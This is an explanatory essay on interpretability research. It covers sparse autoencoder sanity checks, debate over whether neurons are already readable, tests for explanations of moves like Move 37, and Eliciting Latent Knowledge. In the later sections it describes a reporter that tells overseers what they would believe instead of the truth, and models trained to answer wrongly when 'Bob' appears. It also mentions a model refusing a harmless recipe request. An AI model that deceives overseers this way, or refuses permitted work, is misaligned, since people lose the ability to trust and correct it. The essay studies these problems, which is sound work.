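Someone looking for an unfamiliar idea will often start with a sparse autoencoder, because it needs no labels. A dictionary of features can look good and still lack most of what it should contain. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by making artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, with about 20 active at a time. They measured how well each autoencoder rebuilt the activations by the explained variance:

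explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

All four designs tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. The most common true features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, and missing a feature that rare hardly affects the average error. This is a problem for studying surprising outputs, because an idea that experts have never noticed may well be one that the network rarely uses.

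The unexplained 29% of the variance is also a problem, because it could contain whatever determined one unusual output. Researchers can measure its size without knowing what is in it.

On a real language model nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made dictionaries in which some parts stayed at or near random values and training adjusted only the rest. These did almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual measures:

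| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making a targeted change to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The team trained the other parts of the partly random dictionaries, so these dictionaries still learned something. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary features are meaningless, but it means high scores on these measures are weak evidence that the features are the model's own.

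The penalty that keeps few of an autoencoder's features active can also distort them. Suppose a model represents "starts with s" as the direction (1, 0) and "the word short" as (0, 1). When it reads "short", its activations are (1, 1). If the autoencoder describes these with both features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) gives the same activations at a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn the single feature, and its "starts with s" feature doesn't activate on "short". Researchers call this absorption. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, such as a feature for each kind of car. In both cases, removing the general feature to test whether the model uses it removes only part of the information.

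Sparse autoencoders also disappointed in practical tests. In 2025, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes beat them at detecting harmful requests, and the team made further work on autoencoders a lower priority. According to a Stanford blog post, *Methodological disaster zone*, autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of detecting and steering concepts.

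Since then, researchers have worked more on transcoders and on models that answer questions about activations, and have begun to test dictionaries against random ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that although separately trained autoencoders disagree about individual features, the broader sets of directions those features span are reproducible. A claim about a group of features may therefore be safer than a claim about a single feature.

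### Are networks tangled at all?

Researchers built autoencoders because they believed a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had coined the name "microscope AI", argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly mistaken. The essay returns to InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied the best-known evidence for superposition. One of the classifier's neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense.

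He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If networks saved space by packing unrelated things together, the small versions should have had the neurons that were hardest to interpret.

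Cammarata also withdraws a conclusion he and Olah reached in 2019. They had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

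In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by their most generous measure.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The audit's percentages depend on how much weight a rater gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. He has promised more detail in a companion paper. He also works for Goodfire, which would benefit if models proved easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's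 work.

Critics responded quickly. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on clock arithmetic, also disputes the essay.

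Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not directly contradict each other, because someone could name the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to work out how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Heap and colleagues also found many readable labels in random networks, so the 90% would be more informative if compared with the same audit of an untrained Qwen.

The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features are at right angles, so they don't overlap, but both activate the first neuron. The cat-and-car neuron therefore isn't proof of superposition. By the same reasoning, readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere, such as in the running total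 that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

The retrained InceptionV1 is the strongest part of Cammarata's case, because it tests a prediction on which the two theories differ. If he is right about language models too, researchers could start the search for unfamiliar ideas directly from the neurons the network computes with, without using a dictionary. They would still have to show that their names for those neurons were correct.

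### Checks that an explanation can fail

An explanation is worth more if a test could have proved it wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has a gender. Suppose that in the training examples every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be detecting doctors or men, and more examples of the same kind won't show which, but a sentence about a female doctor will. They also cite a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, that didn't carry over to ordinary web text. The most useful new inputs are therefore unlike the ones that suggested the explanation, and the researcher should write down the prediction before running the model.

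Interventions are most convincing when rival explanations predict different results, as in the XOR example. A large effect alone can mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that the song depended on. Removing a feature from a network may likewise impair the network in ways that have little to do with the feature's normal role.

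If several explanations remain after testing, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It also suggests subtler comparisons than a random network, such as a partly trained version of the same network. A partly trained network is the better comparison for a surprising move, since a random network can't play Go at all. If a feature supposedly explains why KataGo rates Move 37 highly, it should be weaker or missing in an earlier version of KataGo that doesn't rate the move highly.

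Researchers can test a method, though not a particular explanation, by planting a feature or goal in a model and checking whether the method finds it. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the method on anything else. Success is less informative because planted knowledge can leave unusually strong traces, as it did in the first draft of the work on secret-keeping models.

A surprising output is the hardest case for nearly all of these checks. People have no independent account of Move 37 to compare an explanation with, so they may be tempted to accept the explanation because it sounds like good Go.

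Move 37 is also a single example, which makes false explanations hard to rule out. If a dictionary has 30,000 features, each active in 1% of positions, about 300 will be active in the position before the move, and a strong player could easily construct a plausible explanation from a few of them. If a second position called for the same idea, only about three features would be active in both by chance, and a third position would probably eliminate those too. In practice more would remain, because similar positions share features. But nobody knows which other positions call for the same idea, and choosing them because they look similar means assuming part of the explanation in advance.

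A researcher could test a candidate explanation on positions that played no part in finding it, and on copies of those positions with one stone moved. They would write down the positions in which the explanation implies that KataGo will favour a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A professional Go player who hasn't seen the explanation would make predictions for the same positions from experience. If the professional did just as well, the explanation would have added nothing to what Go players already know.

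## Could some of the knowledge be beyond human understanding?

An explanation of Move 37 could pass every test and still be useless to Go players if they couldn't follow it. People who call a system's knowledge incomprehensible may mean that it can't be stated briefly, that it depends on concepts people don't have, or that people could grasp it but couldn't check that the explanation they were given matches what the system knows.

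### Choices with no short summary

A chess endgame table gives the result of perfect play for every position with a particular set of pieces. Programmers build it backwards, marking every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one, and repeating until nothing changes. Tables now cover the more than 400 trillion positions with up to seven pieces. The longest forced checkmate in them takes 549 moves. Strong players can look up each of those moves, but for much of the sequence, the only reason they can give for a move is that the other moves take longer or don't win.

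The rules of chess determine all these results, but the results may not follow a pattern people can apply without redoing the calculation. The same could be true of a move AlphaGo chose after a long search, or one a network chose by combining thousands of small factors.

Suppose a network compares two moves using n = 10,000 considerations. All count equally, and each favours one move or the other independently of the rest. An explanation lists k of them. The chance that the listed considerations favour the same move as the full set is approximately

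agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(√(k/n)) / π

| Considerations listed | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 75% |
| 9,000 | 90% |

A player who memorised the best possible set of 100 considerations would predict the network's choices barely better than a coin toss.

The example is extreme. If a few considerations count for much more than the rest, listing those few is enough, as with the five frequencies in clock arithmetic. If many considerations usually favour the same side, what they have in common can stand in for all of them, roughly as a concept like "king safety" does. Real networks seem to vary in how much a few components explain. A small part of an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept most of what the full graph explained, but the components that Du identified in Leela Zero reproduced less than a third of the effect on a ladder move.

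Knowledge with a short description can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess and the backward procedure for generating a whole endgame table would fit on a few pages, but anyone using them has to run the entire calculation. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. An oracle that correctly predicted every experiment would not meet this standard, and neither does an endgame table. The paper puts AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in the same category.

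It is hard to show that no better summary exists. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

People can also learn part of what a table contains. In the late 1970s, the programmer Ken Thompson used a table to defend with a rook against the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had a queen. Browne could have won in 31 moves, but he failed to do it within the 50 that the rules allow. After studying the endgame, he tried again from another position that was also a win in 31. He captured the rook on his 50th move, having learned enough to win while still playing far from perfectly.

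AlphaGo's policy network has fewer than four million weights, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the network can't store a separate answer for each one. It must have compressed what it learned into regularities, but there may be too many of them, or they may be too complex, for a person to use.

### Concepts that people lack

Been Kim pictures human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping regions. Schut and colleagues argue that most interpretability research has tried to fit the machine's knowledge into the overlap, even though people have the most to learn from the machine knowledge outside it.

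Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world into different concepts. Even where a machine seems to have a human concept, they expect closer inspection to reveal differences. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rename it sentiment_M (M for machine), as a reminder that it may not match what people mean by sentiment. Their example of a concept that people lack altogether is whatever general pattern led AlphaGo to Move 37.

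They don't expect the difference to disappear as models improve. They argue that models may have moved closer to human concepts while catching up with people, but that a model that outperforms people can, by definition, do something people can't. This doesn't show that the model uses different concepts, since a program can also outperform people by calculating further with the same ones.

Critics might reply that existing words are enough because people can combine them to describe new ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be possible for any concept, but the description could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". If that is the main difficulty, a concept without a word is inconvenient but still learnable, as pins and forks were before chess players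 named them.

Kim thinks that teaching can narrow the gap. She draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. The study with grandmasters recruited champions partly because AlphaZero's ideas were most likely to fall within that zone for the world's best players. The grandmasters' scores rose. The shared language Kim hopes for would only have to be useful, not perfect, according to the abstract of her 2022 ICLR talk, *Beyond interpretability*.

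### Teaching new words to models and people

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught invented words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word. For each invented word, the team adjusted only that word's numbers until using it in a request produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They then asked the model what the word meant, and tested the model's description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word.

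In these results, 0% is the model's ordinary behaviour and 100% is an effect as strong as in the training examples:

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's descriptions usually worked, even though it had never seen definitions of the words. But a description that works on a model may mean something else to people. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for a larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 to 4. "Lack" largely passed the test, but it would badly mislead a person who took it as a definition.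 Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

There is less evidence about conveying a concept from a model to people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had an earlier Gemma model rate several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word, good_M, on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. The model's own ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for answers to requests for something "extremely good_M" and 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". When asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, the model refused, which fits its habit of giving refusals low ratings. The word therefore revealed something about the model's standards, but nothing that people would find hard to understand.

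Kim and colleagues, who want models to act as teachers, imagine a more ambitious version in which a language model with AlphaZero's skill would introduce a concept under a name such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles suited to the player, and answer questions. They acknowledge that knowledge beyond human ability would be hard to validate directly.

### Solutions that physicists can't follow

Mario Krenn, whose program Melvin led physicists to entanglement by path identity, is more worried. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he expects that computers will probably soon produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he hopes that tools, perhaps using AI themselves, will break such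 solutions into manageable parts. Grace Huckins interviewed Krenn for the book *The Prediction Revolution*, and MIT Technology Review published an excerpt on 30 November 2026, titled "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?".

Krenn's research gives some grounds for this hope. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech, used software that Krenn had first developed to look for better designs for LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* recounts that the first designs were a mess nobody could follow. Even after simplifying them, the team took months to understand why one of them worked. That design circulates light in an extra three-kilometre ring, probably exploiting a way to reduce quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified in theory decades earlier. Adhikari estimates that it would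 have made LIGO 10–15% more sensitive.

In another case, Krenn's student Soren Arlt used software to design an experiment that entangles particles with no shared past. Krenn was convinced the design was wrong. It turned out to use ideas from a separate area of optics and was simpler than the design physicists had used since 1993. According to Quanta Magazine, a team in China later built the experiment, and it worked.

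In both cases, physicists already knew the underlying ideas but had not thought of combining them this way. They could also calculate what each mirror or crystal did. Breaking a solution into parts helps when each part makes sense separately and the parts affect one another in only a few ways. It would help much less with 10,000 equally important considerations, because a person could understand each one and still be unable to predict their combined effect.

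Kim's approach may not transfer easily to physics either. According to Newsroom America's summary, Huckins points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to colleagues.

Some physicists care less about understanding. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone quotes David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Admir Greljo of the University of Basel argues that people could verify an AI's results by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will share new mathematics they can't explain to people, in which case insisting on human understanding would slow progress. It still concludes that physics needs explicit theories that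 experiments could refute.

Greljo's proposal works when people can observe whether a prediction came true, but it is less reliable when the system can also affect what they observe.

### Accounts that people can't check

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's machinery, while people watch through a camera. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor may have to represent the theft internally to make an accurate forecast, but it outputs only an image of a diamond.

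People could therefore train a "reporter", a second system that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They want it to translate what the predictor represents. But it could instead work out what a person watching the camera would believe:

| Situation | Camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
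| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably supply correct answers only for the first two situations, where both reporters agree, so training on those answers can't favour the translator. If the training examples include a hidden theft, people will label it "yes" and training will reward the imitator. When a network has several possible explanations, researchers can test a case where they disagree, but that doesn't work for the two reporters because people would mark the translator's correct answer as a mistake.

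Better cameras would expose more thefts, but a more capable system might find ways round those too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring the simplest reporter, which would help if translation were simpler than imitation. But if the predictor's concepts are very unlike people's, a translation could be extremely long, and a model of human judgement might be simpler. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case they could think of, so their failure to find one doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce an imitator.

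Activation oracles are a kind of reporter, since researchers train them largely on questions with known answers. If someone trained a similar system to explain KataGo's moves and rewarded explanations that professionals found convincing, the system might learn what convinces professionals instead of what KataGo computes.

### Looking for truth without labels

Because the problem comes from human labels, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activations of each group, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the word "yes". They then trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, by minimising

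(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when prompts led a model to answer wrongly.

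Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that properties other than truth also fit this formula. For any property of a question, such as whether the word "banana" follows it, a probe could assign a probability of 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so this probe gets a perfect score without detecting truth.

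The same thing happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "banana" or "shed" to film reviews, the method tended to identify the added word instead of whether the review was positive. When they included the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to identify her opinion. The second result is more serious for the vault, where the danger is that a reporter gives someone's belief instead of the truth.

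Later work that used some labels has had more success. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes with correct labels on prompts without "Bob". On prompts with the name, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it had trained on. The correct answer was therefore often still readable, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers had planted the errors, which can make such behaviour unusually easy to detect.

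In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Burns and colleagues used the model's outputs instead of its activations. They searched for a set of answers in which the model could predict each one from the others, then trained the model on that set. For checking solutions to maths problems and for questions about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct answers. It failed to recover an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, presumably because that preference wasn't salient to the model. The method therefore finds a way of sorting the examples that already comes naturally to the model, and sorting by common human beliefs might come as naturally as sorting by truth.

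All these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already had, because they needed the answers to score the methods. A method could do well in every experiment and still follow human opinion on questions that people get wrong.
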